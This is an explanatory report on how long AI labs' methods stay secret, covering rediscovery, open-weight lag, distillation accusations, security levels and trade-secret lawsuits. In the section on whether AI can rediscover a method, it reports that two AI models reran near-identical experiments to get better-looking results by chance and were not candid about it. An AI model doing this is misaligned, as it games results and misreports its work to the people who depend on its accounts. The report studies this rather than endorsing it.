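Automation had begun to replace some of these skills before AI agents could do research. In 2024, training of Meta's largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Software handled about 99% of these interruptions, so engineers rarely had to restart jobs by hand.

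AI agents can also take over less routine work, but people still supply much of the judgement. A lab would still have suffered from losing its best people in the autumn of 2026, when people at Google DeepMind steered or contributed to most code changes and Claude was not yet doing any of Anthropic's measured research work with full autonomy.

Agents may still improve at this by learning from what experts do. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that language models can uncover tacit knowledge from experts' decisions and put it into words that help novices. This avoids a weakness of interviews, which depend on experts' ability to explain their own reasoning. Frontier labs have plenty of suitable material. For example, the work records and Slack messages that Anthropic used to estimate Claude's share of its research could teach an agent how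 the company's best researchers choose and interpret experiments.

A company that did this would depend less on any one employee, because a researcher who resigned would leave more of their know-how behind. A rival that hired them would also gain less. Newcomers would benefit too, because public models can already explain much of what earlier teams had to find out for themselves. Routine skills would probably spread to everyone, while experience with the largest training runs would stay inside the few companies that have the records.

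Relying on agents could also erode the companies' own know-how. Weapons designers developed their judgement by working beside senior colleagues for years and comparing predictions with test results. If agents do most of the debugging, junior researchers will get less of this practice, and a lab may eventually have few people who can tell when its agents are wrong.

*Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, quotes Spinardi and MacKenzie's definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that cannot be stored or passed on entirely by impersonal means, such as documents or computer files. An AI model that learned from engineers' decisions would be an exception. Perhaps no one could put what it had learned into words, but the company could copy the model to another data centre in minutes, and so could anyone who stole its weights.

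## How soon rivals rediscover or imitate a secret

A private method gives a lab an advantage only until its rivals have the same method or one as good. They may steal it or hire someone who knows it, but they can also catch up in four other ways. A rival can make the same discovery without knowing that anyone else has. It can hear that something is possible and find its own way of doing it. It can reconstruct the method from public evidence, such as a paper, a price list or the way a model behaves. Or it can use distillation, which copies some of what the leader's model can do without revealing how the leader built it.

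A lab that releases nothing and keeps quiet about its results prevents all of these except independent discovery.

### Independent discovery

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. They argued that an invention becomes close to inevitable once a society has the knowledge and tools it depends on. Calculus is one of their examples. Newton had his version by about 1666 but kept it mostly to himself, and Leibniz developed his own in 1675.

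In the early 1960s the sociologist Robert Merton argued that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science. He thought many discoveries seem to have a single author only because other researchers gave up when they saw the result in print. He and Elinor Barber studied 264 multiple discoveries. In about a fifth, the discoveries came within a year of each other, and in about a third they were ten or more years apart.

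On this account, secrets in AI should be fairly short-lived, because the leading labs read the same papers, buy similar chips and work on the same problems. Secrecy even encourages duplication, since researchers who never see a rival's result have no reason to stop looking for it. But both lists contain only discoveries that more than one person made, so we can't use them to estimate how many discoveries would have waited decades for a second discoverer.

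Cryptography provides better evidence because some organisations kept methods secret and admitted it years later. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised the encryption method now called RSA. Three researchers at MIT found it independently in 1977, after a public paper had posed the problem. By 1974 IBM knew about differential cryptanalysis, a technique for attacking ciphers, which outsiders did not publish until 1990. Few people outside government worked on cryptography in the early 1970s, whereas thousands now work on language models.

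A simple model shows why the number of rivals matters. Suppose that n rivals are looking for a method, and that each has the same constant chance h per year of finding it, independently of the others. The average time until the first one succeeds is

1 / (n × h),

and the average time until the last one does is

(1 / h) × (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n).

If five rivals would each need five years on average to find a method (h = 0.2), the first succeeds after an average of one year and the last after 11.4 years. A lab could therefore lose exclusivity quite soon but keep an advantage over most of the field for a long time. If news that the method works cuts each rival's average to six months, the first needs about five weeks and the last about 14 months. Real labs learn from one another and share many assumptions, so their discoveries probably come closer together than this.

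### How long rivals have taken

| Advance | First known date | Rival version | Lead time | What the rival had to go on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA encryption | GCHQ, November 1973 | MIT, 1977 | About 3.5 years | A public paper posing the problem |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, 1974 | Biham and Shamir, 1990 | About 16 years | Public ciphers to attack |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI, May 2020 | Meta's OPT-175B, May 2022 | 24 months | A detailed paper |
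| AlphaFold 2 | DeepMind, November 2020 | RoseTTAFold, mid-2021 | About 7 months | An outline of the design |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI, March 2023 | Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | 12 months | A report without methods, and access to the model |
| o1 | OpenAI, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 130 days | An announcement, and access to the model |

(For the AI systems, the lead time starts when the developer made its result public, because outsiders rarely know when it found the method.)

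AlphaFold 2 is the clearest case of rivals working from an outline. DeepMind showed in a public contest that it could predict the shapes of proteins far better than anyone else, but described the design only in general terms. Outsiders knew, for example, that the system used attention to compare related protein sequences, but not its exact architecture, loss function or training techniques. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team still reproduced most of its performance in about seven months. The team's system, RoseTTAFold, scored about 80% on the contest's measure of structural similarity, against 90% for AlphaFold 2, and may have used half the training compute. DeepMind published its full method on the same day as the RoseTTAFold paper, so nobody knows how long rivals would have taken to close the remaining gap without it.

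Rivals can take a long time to match a model even when most of its methods are public. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper described the architecture and gave most of the training settings, but researchers could not obtain a comparable model of the same size for two years. AI21 Labs had a comparable commercial model after 15 months. EleutherAI, a group made up largely of part-time volunteers, released a 20-billion-parameter model after 21 months, and borrowed settings from the GPT-3 paper because it could not afford to test its own. These groups were short mainly of money, chips and engineers.

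GPT-4 kept its lead for a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it on the Arena leaderboard. OpenAI had withheld its methods, but training GPT-4 had also taken an enormous amount of compute, so it is unclear from the delay alone whether secrecy or the need for compute held rivals back.

Reasoning models spread faster. OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning from users but said that it had used reinforcement learning and that the model improved with more training and more time to think. DeepSeek previewed R1 ten weeks later, but it had published GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method behind R1, seven months before o1 came out. R1 was therefore probably partly independent work and partly prompted by OpenAI's announcement. Epoch AI has heard second-hand that Anthropic reproduced the technique within about two weeks of the announcement, though Anthropic did not release a reasoning model until February 2025.

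An announcement helps rivals because it shows them that the idea can work. They still have to find a version that works, and then perhaps spend three months on a training run while the leader makes further progress. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if they could just copy what the leaders had learned.

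Six cases are far too few to give a typical lead time. In all six, somebody eventually caught up. A table like this can't include methods that no rival has found yet or that their owners never mentioned.

### How far open-weight models trail

The most regular evidence on imitation comes from open-weight models, because anyone can test them and compare them with earlier closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days between the first time a publicly available closed model reached each major open model's score on a general index and the release of the open model's weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026, and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind.

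Measuring on release day makes the open models' lag look shorter than it usually is. By 3 December, a month after its weights came out, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, because no better open model had replaced it. If a new open leader appears every three months, the average lag is about six weeks longer than the lag on release day. This partly explains why Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months for 2026 on its own index. That lag equals about 8 points on the index, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

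The strongest American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 175 days behind when Amazon released it in December. Amazon owns far more chips than Moonshot uses, so a shortage of compute is unlikely to fully explain Ergo's longer lag.

The gap varies by area, and governments have measured it most carefully in hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses it to judge how long defenders have before today's best hacking abilities become available without safeguards.

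| Source and date | Open model | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 70 short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Combined cyber index | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three new, better-defended networks | About 5 months |

AISI found that leading open-weight models trailed the frontier in cyber skills by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, a June model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on short tasks with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 got only as far as the older Opus 4.5 in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI considers the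 network results weaker evidence than the short tasks because there are fewer of them, and because a model may stall due to poor long-term planning as well as weak hacking skills.

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a slightly wider gap, which Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* dates to 16 October. The two organisations used different tests and models, so the difference doesn't mean that open models fell back over the summer. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) judged that the gap was roughly unchanged, though neither model completed the hardest new network. A few months can still mean a large difference in capability when the frontier is moving quickly. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for cyber work when it came out, but significantly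 less capable than the strongest closed American models.

### Why a gap in capability is not the life of a secret

These figures measure the time between public releases, about four to seven months, so they don't establish how long a lab's secrets last. The leader may have had its method long before it released anything. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

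Let D be the time between the leader's discovery of a method and its release of a model that uses it. Let S be the time between the leader's discovery and the moment a rival has the method too, and B the time the rival then needs to build and release its own model. The gap between the two releases is

G = S + B − D.

OpenAI's reasoning project existed by November 2023, about ten months before o1 was released. DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model about two months after o1, and R1 about four months after o1. If OpenAI's method already worked in November 2023, DeepSeek's releases followed 12 to 14 months later. Assuming DeepSeek needed three months to turn the method into a released model, it had the method nine to eleven months after OpenAI did, which is more than twice the gap between the two companies' releases.

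The performance gap between a leader and its rivals does not reliably show how long a secret lasts. A rival may know exactly what the leader did and remain behind for a year because it lacks the chips to do it. Or it may match the leader's scores with better data or a different technique, without ever discovering the secret. A steady gap of four months could arise if every secret lasted four months, or if a few lasted for years and rivals made up most of the difference by distilling the leader's models.

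### What distillation can and can't copy

In the original form of distillation, the student model learns from the teacher's full probabilities. At each step the teacher gives every possible next token v a probability p(v), the student gives it q(v), and training reduces

Σ p(v) × log(p(v) / q(v)),

which is zero when the two agree. A rival that buys access to a closed model normally sees only the token y that the teacher chose, so it trains the student to reduce −log q(y) instead. Averaged over enough samples, this pushes the student towards the same probabilities, but each example carries much less information.

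It still works well. DeepSeek used R1 to help produce about 800,000 worked examples, or some 4 billion tokens, and trained several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen models on them. Epoch AI gives the results on two sets of mathematics problems, AIME and the easier MATH, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
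| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student keeps most of the teacher's ability, although R1 has 671 billion parameters in total, about 21 times as many. The smallest does respectably on MATH, but its AIME score is almost two thirds lower than the teacher's. On GPQA, where guessing among four answers would give 25%, it has learned very little. The MATH scores alone therefore barely show the limits of distillation.

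Smaller student models also tend to lose factual knowledge, and a developer can aim distillation at a few popular benchmarks, which makes the copy look better than it is. Rivals can distil only from models they can use, so if the leader keeps its best model internal or sells it only to selected customers, they have to learn from an older or weaker one. Distillation can shorten a lead in capability without revealing how the leader trained its model. Epoch AI thinks a lab that wants strong reasoning across many kinds of task will probably still need its own large-scale reinforcement learning, where the model learns from trial and error.

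### The accusations against Chinese labs

American companies say that Chinese rivals are distilling their models on a large scale. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese labs used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of its terms of service. Anthropic attributes over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

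DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, accounts for less than 1% of the alleged total. If each exchange averaged 10,000 tokens, the figure Epoch AI uses for MiniMax, DeepSeek would have collected about 1.5 billion tokens, less than half of what it used to distil R1 into the Qwen models. But some of these exchanges may have been unusually valuable. Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade answers against a rubric. Such grades can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, so they would help a rival with the stage of training that copied answers can't replace.

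The allegation about MiniMax is the most relevant to lead time. Anthropic says it was watching MiniMax's campaign when it released a new Claude model, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If that is true, a rival can begin learning from a new model within a day of its release.

Anthropic bases its attributions on internet addresses, payment methods and details of the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This evidence is fairly specific, but the post includes no logs that an outsider could check. Anthropic also competes with these companies and supports export controls on chips, and it uses the episode to argue that Chinese progress does not show that the controls have failed. Defense One (2026) reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint that month in a letter to members of a House committee, saying it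 had seen signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models.

In a White House memo on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation and promised to help American companies detect and punish it (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). He named no company, and wrote that the copies lack the full capabilities of the American models but sell for less (Washington Examiner, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*). A day earlier, a House committee had advanced a bill that would create a public list of offenders and allow sanctions against them (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*).

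DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax do not appear to have answered Anthropic's charges publicly. The Chinese government did respond to the memo. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson called the American claims groundless, and the embassy in Washington said that China attaches great importance to intellectual property. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, American officials accused the company of distilling from American models. According to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, Beijing denied that Chinese companies had distilled from American models and argued that distillation is common in both countries.

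Some borrowing also goes from Chinese to American companies. O'Brien notes that the company behind the coding tool Cursor acknowledged building its latest product on a Moonshot model, though Moonshot had published that model for anyone to use.

Even if the accusations are accurate, they don't show how much of the Chinese labs' progress came from distillation. MiniMax allegedly collected almost four times as many exchanges as Moonshot, yet Moonshot later released the stronger open models. Something else, perhaps better methods or engineers, must account for the difference.

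### Whether AI can rediscover a method

Labs could discover each other's methods independently much faster if they could hand the search to AI. Epoch AI tested this in October 2026. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, in which two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, tried to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one they had never seen. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its own earlier mistakes. Each AI had 3,000 hours of GPU time, a strong existing method to improve on and no internet access.

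On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but this fell to 15% after correcting for how much the technique slowed training. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments to get better-looking results by chance, and neither was candid about it. Sol's small gain seems to have come from adapting methods it already had access to.

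The paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, but neither could match its result. Fable 5.1 tried the published method, got several bad results and dropped it. Access to the method did not spare the models the work of making it run properly, much as written instructions did not spare the laser builders Collins studied.

The test covers one method and a handful of attempts, and the comparison is a little biased against the models. Owen and Bye chose a human paper already known to have succeeded, while many human teams with the same budget would also have found nothing. For now, though, a lab probably can't count on AI to rediscover a rival's secret for a few thousand dollars. Any lab that eventually can will reduce how long other labs' secrets last, as well as find new ones of its own.

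### What data would settle the question

A proper estimate would need a list of methods showing when the discoverer first got each one working, when each rival did, and how the rival came by it. The list would have to include methods that are still secret. Suppose a survey follows ten secrets for 18 months, and rivals find four of them, after 3, 5, 8 and 14 months. Those four lasted 7.5 months on average, but the other six lasted at least 18 months, so the typical life of a secret is more than twice the average for the four that rivals found.

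Only the labs have records of when they discovered their unpublished techniques, in experiment logs and internal messages. They could release these dates once a technique is obsolete. GCHQ disclosed its encryption work after 24 years, but a delay of two or three years would be more useful in AI. Alternatively, several labs could give dated lists of techniques to an outside evaluator, who would publish only how often the same technique appeared on more than one list and how many months apart the labs discovered it.

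Experiments could fill some of the remaining gaps without access to any lab's secrets. Researchers could repeat Epoch AI's test with many methods, giving some teams no information, some the size of the gain, some a one-paragraph description, and some the full paper. Comparing the GPU time each group needed would show how much a lab helps its rivals by announcing a result, and how much more by explaining it.

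## How techniques leak or are stolen, and what protection costs

A rival that fails to rediscover a method may still get it from the lab that found it, by stealing files, hiring someone who knows it or hearing a careless remark. Labs can reduce these risks with security measures, lawsuits and employment contracts, but the strictest measures also slow the research they protect.

### Why a method is harder to guard than a model

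A lab can keep a model's weights on a few well-guarded servers, but it can't confine a method that way because staff need it in their code, documents and conversations. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list six properties that affect the risk of a leak or theft. The first four in this table determine how hard an insight is to protect, and the last two determine how much a thief would want it.

| Property | What raises the risk |
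|---|---|
| Size | One person can memorise the idea or explain it in a few sentences |
| Access | Many employees need it for their work |
| Location | Copies exist in code, slides, design documents and people's heads |
| Observability | Outsiders can infer it from a model's answers, speed or price |
| Transferability | It works for many kinds of model and hardware |
| Shelf life | It will stay useful, and unknown to rivals, for a long time |

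A technique is easier to steal than a model because it takes up far less data. A model the size of Meta's Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, takes up about 816 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. If the lab's servers could send out only one megabyte a second, copying the model would take more than nine days, and the security team would have a good chance of noticing. At the same speed, a page of text explaining a method would take a few thousandths of a second to copy, and an employee could also just remember it.

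The effect of access is easy to underestimate. Suppose that n people know a secret and that each has a chance p of giving it away in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that it gets out within the year is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each person who knows a technique has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one of them does is about 10% for ten people and 63% for a hundred. Real employees differ in how careful they are, but a lab that uses a method in its main training run usually has to tell many engineers about it.

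Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable a method is and how complicated it is, so a valuable method may be easy to steal. The transformer's core attention mechanism, for example, is a compact idea, and experts they consulted thought such an idea could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

### What worries security experts most

These 20 experts took part in a workshop that RAND held in San Francisco in May 2025, ten in the room and ten contributing separately. They had backgrounds in AI research, safety, hardware and software security. They judged, yes or no, whether attackers at five levels of skill could use each route to a lab's secrets, and whether defences would stop them. The researchers converted the combined answers to a five-point scale, then compared the attackers' scores with the defences' scores to find where their draft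 security levels were too weak or too strong.

The resulting report, published by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues in July 2026, lists 44 routes in nine categories. Most come from an earlier RAND report on protecting weights. Six are new, including former employees, people who draw out secrets in conversation and strangers who read a screen over someone's shoulder. These six matter little for weights, because a trillion numbers are too many to read off a screen.

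Only seven of the 44 routes fall under human intelligence, which covers bribery, extortion and planted job candidates, but the experts consistently gave it the highest priority. They also worried about employees who accidentally reveal information at conferences or among friends. They thought that even an amateur with $1,000 and a few days could exploit a former employee, an exposed password or a badly configured system, because these attacks rely on mistakes the lab has already made.

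A coding assistant that can read a company's whole codebase may also reveal a restricted technique to an employee who isn't allowed to see it. This risk has probably grown since the workshop. Anthropic, for example, has already used Claude to study its own staff's work, and an agent with that kind of access can connect information that the company keeps separate.

The ratings come from only 20 people and describe what attackers could do, not how often each route leads to a leak. They also don't measure how much harm the theft of a particular method would cause, which the researchers deliberately left for each lab to judge. Aschenbrenner's 2024 claim that the labs were leaking badly fits the experts' concerns, but nobody has published a count of leaks that could confirm it.

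### Five levels of protection

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five cumulative levels of security, each meant to stop a stronger attacker than the last. A lab adds each level to the matching protections for its model weights.

| Level | Attacker | Examples of what the lab does | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Strong logins, encrypted disks, intrusion detection | Very small |
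| 2 | One professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Shares sensitive work only with teams that need it, trains staff, follows set procedures when people leave | Small |
| 3 | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million, or an insider | Creates formal compartments, labels documents, monitors unusual behaviour, bans personal devices for research | Noticeable limits on daily work |
| 4 | 100 specialists with state support, a year, up to $10 million | Disconnects key networks, shields rooms, restricts travel and remote work | Changes how the whole organisation works |
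| 5 | 1,000 specialists with state support, several years, up to $1 billion | Moves work to isolated sites, vets staff, bans remote work, may house staff on site | Security takes priority even when systems fail |

The experts largely agreed about the first two levels, which cost little and which many frontier labs may already meet. At level 3 the lab must also guard against its own staff, because one knowledgeable employee can carry out a complete theft alone. The lab blocks removable drives and uses software to look for odd patterns in what people open and copy.

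At level 4 these rules extend to employees' private lives. Staff must report certain relationships and let the lab review their social media posts. They must also take holidays, so that a colleague covering for them can spot anything strange. The lab gives up AI coding assistants that run on someone else's computers. This would be a minor inconvenience for Anthropic or OpenAI, which can run their own models, but a serious handicap for a small lab that relies on those companies' models.

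A lab can't reach level 5 quickly, because building the sites and vetting the staff could take years and might require the government's help. Even then, the researchers claim only that such a lab could "plausibly" stop most top-priority operations by the strongest states.

Experts from ordinary cybersecurity questioned whether measures like soundproofing were worth the money, while those from the intelligence world mostly considered them essential against foreign states. They disagreed more about whether a given lab's secrets justified the strictest measures than about what those measures would achieve or how much they would disrupt research. A lab can also protect some things more than others, for example by choosing level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods if it thinks spies are more likely to go after the weights.

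### What dividing knowledge costs

The main defence at the higher levels is compartmentalisation, dividing knowledge among staff so that few people, or none, have all of it. A spy who gets a job at the lab then learns about only one part of the work.

Suppose a lab has 100 researchers who all know its four best methods, and each researcher has a 1% chance per year of leaking what they know. Each method then has a 63% chance of leaking within a year. If the lab splits the researchers into four groups of 25 and tells each group about one method, that chance falls to 22%. But the number of pairs of researchers who can discuss their work freely falls by about three quarters, from 4,950 to 1,200.

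How much this matters depends on how often progress comes from combining ideas. The OPT-175B team's debates suggest it often does, because a single problem could involve the data, the hardware and the training settings. An engineer who could see only the hardware logs would have had much more trouble diagnosing it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, barring staff from working in more than one top compartment would be particularly hard in AI research.

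General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted scientists to know only what they needed for their own work, but Robert Oppenheimer won an exception for Los Alamos, where they discussed problems across divisions. That openness helped them design the plutonium bomb, and it also gave the spy Klaus Fuchs access to much of the design.

For a rough idea of when secrecy pays, suppose that methods improve threefold a year at full research speed. A lab works at a fraction s of that speed, and a rival that does no research of its own learns each method L years after the lab finds it. The lab's lead is then worth

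M = 3^(s × L).

With s = 1 and L = 0.5, M is 1.7. If stricter security slows research by 20% but keeps methods secret for a full year, M rises to 2.4. If it keeps them secret only a month or so longer than before (L = 0.6), M stays at about 1.7 and the lab gains nothing. The lab would also lose ground to a rival that makes its own discoveries at full speed, by a factor of about 1.25 every year. Strict secrecy therefore makes more sense for a lab far ahead of its imitators than for one in a close race with equals.

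A lab could make protection less burdensome by restricting access to only its most important methods. But labs often recognise these methods only after a large training run, when many people have already seen them.

### What courts have established

The most detailed public evidence of how employees take secrets comes from court cases, which usually start with copied files. Conversations leave much less evidence, so court cases probably underrepresent the human leaks that RAND's experts feared most.

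In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding copied more than two thousand pages from Google's network to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

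The files described Google's AI chips, a custom network card and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer, so they concerned the machinery for training models more than the methods for improving them. Ding's lawyers argued that Google had guarded the files too loosely for them to count as trade secrets. They said that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents and that some of the information was already in patents (Poritz, 2026, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*). The jury convicted Ding anyway, but if the defence was right about access, Google was not meeting even RAND's level 2 for those documents.

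In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions, which required proof that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria's finding that the evidence merely suggested an intent "to make money off the Chinese government". The theft convictions stand, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. But The Wire China reported that prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded the secrets to anybody, so the case doesn't show that any rival gained from them.

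On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year minus a day in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the American government sanctioned Ding's company, along with a Chinese start-up investor called MiraclePlus and three related investment entities. It accuses them of taking part in or supporting the theft, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The government can impose such sanctions without proving the accusation at trial.

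Elon Musk's xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, and separately sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching staff and encouraging them to steal source code. In the suit against Li, xAI won a temporary restraining order. Beck Reed Riden's *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI* explains that the court found xAI likely to succeed on its trade-secret claim. This finding was preliminary and did not establish that Li stole anything.

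Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI twice. In February 2026 she wrote that Li and another engineer had moved xAI's code onto their own devices, but that there was "no indication that OpenAI told or encouraged them to do so", according to Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend*. Judges generally take the facts in a complaint as true at that stage, so this was not a finding that the engineers had moved the code. Lin let xAI revise its complaint, then dismissed the revised version on 15 June without allowing further amendment. She reasoned that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

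Under that reasoning, a lot of know-how can move between labs. A company can ask a recruit how they approached a problem, and the answer may be worth more than a file. xAI's lawyers complained that they could not find evidence of encouragement without seeing OpenAI's records, but the dismissal denied them access.

Even with those records, xAI would have had to show that OpenAI used what the engineers took. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* suggests this could be harder than showing that OpenAI had encouraged the engineers. A stolen training method leaves no obvious mark on the finished model, and a rival can often plausibly claim to have found the method independently.

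On 10 July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI, its hardware company io Products and two former Apple employees, Chang Liu and Tang Yew Tan. The dispute is about consumer devices, not methods for building AI models, but it also concerns knowledge that moves between companies through hiring. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026), Apple alleges that the two used its confidential information to help develop hardware and to learn more from Apple staff in job interviews, and that they taught recruits how to avoid scrutiny when leaving. More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, though hiring them is legal and the number is not evidence of theft.

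OpenAI says it knows of no evidence that Apple's complaint has merit, and the defendants have agreed to a forensic inspection (The Dispute Index, *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees*, 2026). OpenAI also agreed not to use the alleged secrets while the case continues (Mendes, *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets amid ongoing lawsuit*, 2026). In mid-October the judge, Edward Davila, said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction barring their use (Claims Journal, *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker*, 2026). At the end of the month he ordered OpenAI to hand over more information about its recruitment and its employees' devices (AppleInsider, *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information*, 2026).

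None of these steps decides whether OpenAI or the two employees stole anything. OpenAI has made a similar accusation in return, which is also unproven. It alleges that a former employee gave Apple confidential files about an unreleased AI product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*.

### Limits on where researchers can work

A lab can avoid the difficulty of proving theft by stopping employees from joining a rival. One way is a non-compete clause, a promise not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving. In California, where most American frontier labs are based, courts refuse to enforce nearly all such clauses, under a rule from 1872. Employees there still have to keep trade secrets, but they can start work at a rival the day after they leave and bring their general skill with them.

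The legal scholar Ronald Gilson (1999), in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*, argued that this rule helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology companies along Route 128 near Boston. Massachusetts enforced non-competes, while Californian engineers could move freely and spread their tacit knowledge from company to company. Each company would have preferred to keep its own staff, but all of them benefited from hiring one another's. Gilson thought the law came first and made possible the culture of openness that others had credited for the Valley's success.

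Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006), in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley*, found some support for this. Computer workers in Silicon Valley changed employers about as often as those elsewhere in California, and more often than those in computer clusters outside the state. But Californians in other industries did not change employers more often than people in other states, so the law can't be the whole explanation. The study measured job changes, but not whether the knowledge that moved with people led to more innovation.

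If Gilson is right, a Californian lab's lead over its neighbours should be short, but Californian labs as a group could stay well ahead of more distant rivals. Axios reports that Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the transformer paper, left Google for OpenAI in 2026. Such a move can narrow the gap between two American labs without helping a Chinese one.

Britain gives employers more power. English courts enforce a non-compete if it goes no further than the employer reasonably needs to protect its business. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind was using non-competes to keep some departing British staff from joining competitors for six months, and some senior researchers for a year, while continuing to pay them. Some staff also had long notice periods.

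A departing researcher's knowledge of DeepMind's latest techniques loses much of its value during the paid wait before they can join a rival. DeepSeek took only months to match o1, so some techniques could stop being secret before a year's wait ends. The researcher's judgement and practical skill go out of date much more slowly, and the rival still gets them eventually. DeepMind also has to pay salaries to people who do no work, and it loses candidates who prefer a Californian contract.

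Chinese authorities have gone further and restricted travel. In 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that they had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid trips to the United States, and The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Such restrictions make it harder for foreigners to recruit these researchers or learn from them in casual conversation. They also keep the researchers from hearing what others are working on, which hurts a lab that is trying to catch up.

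Governments can also control know-how as an export. In the United States, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national counts as an export to that person's country, even if both people are in the same office. Applying this rule widely to training methods would disrupt American labs, because many of their researchers are foreign.

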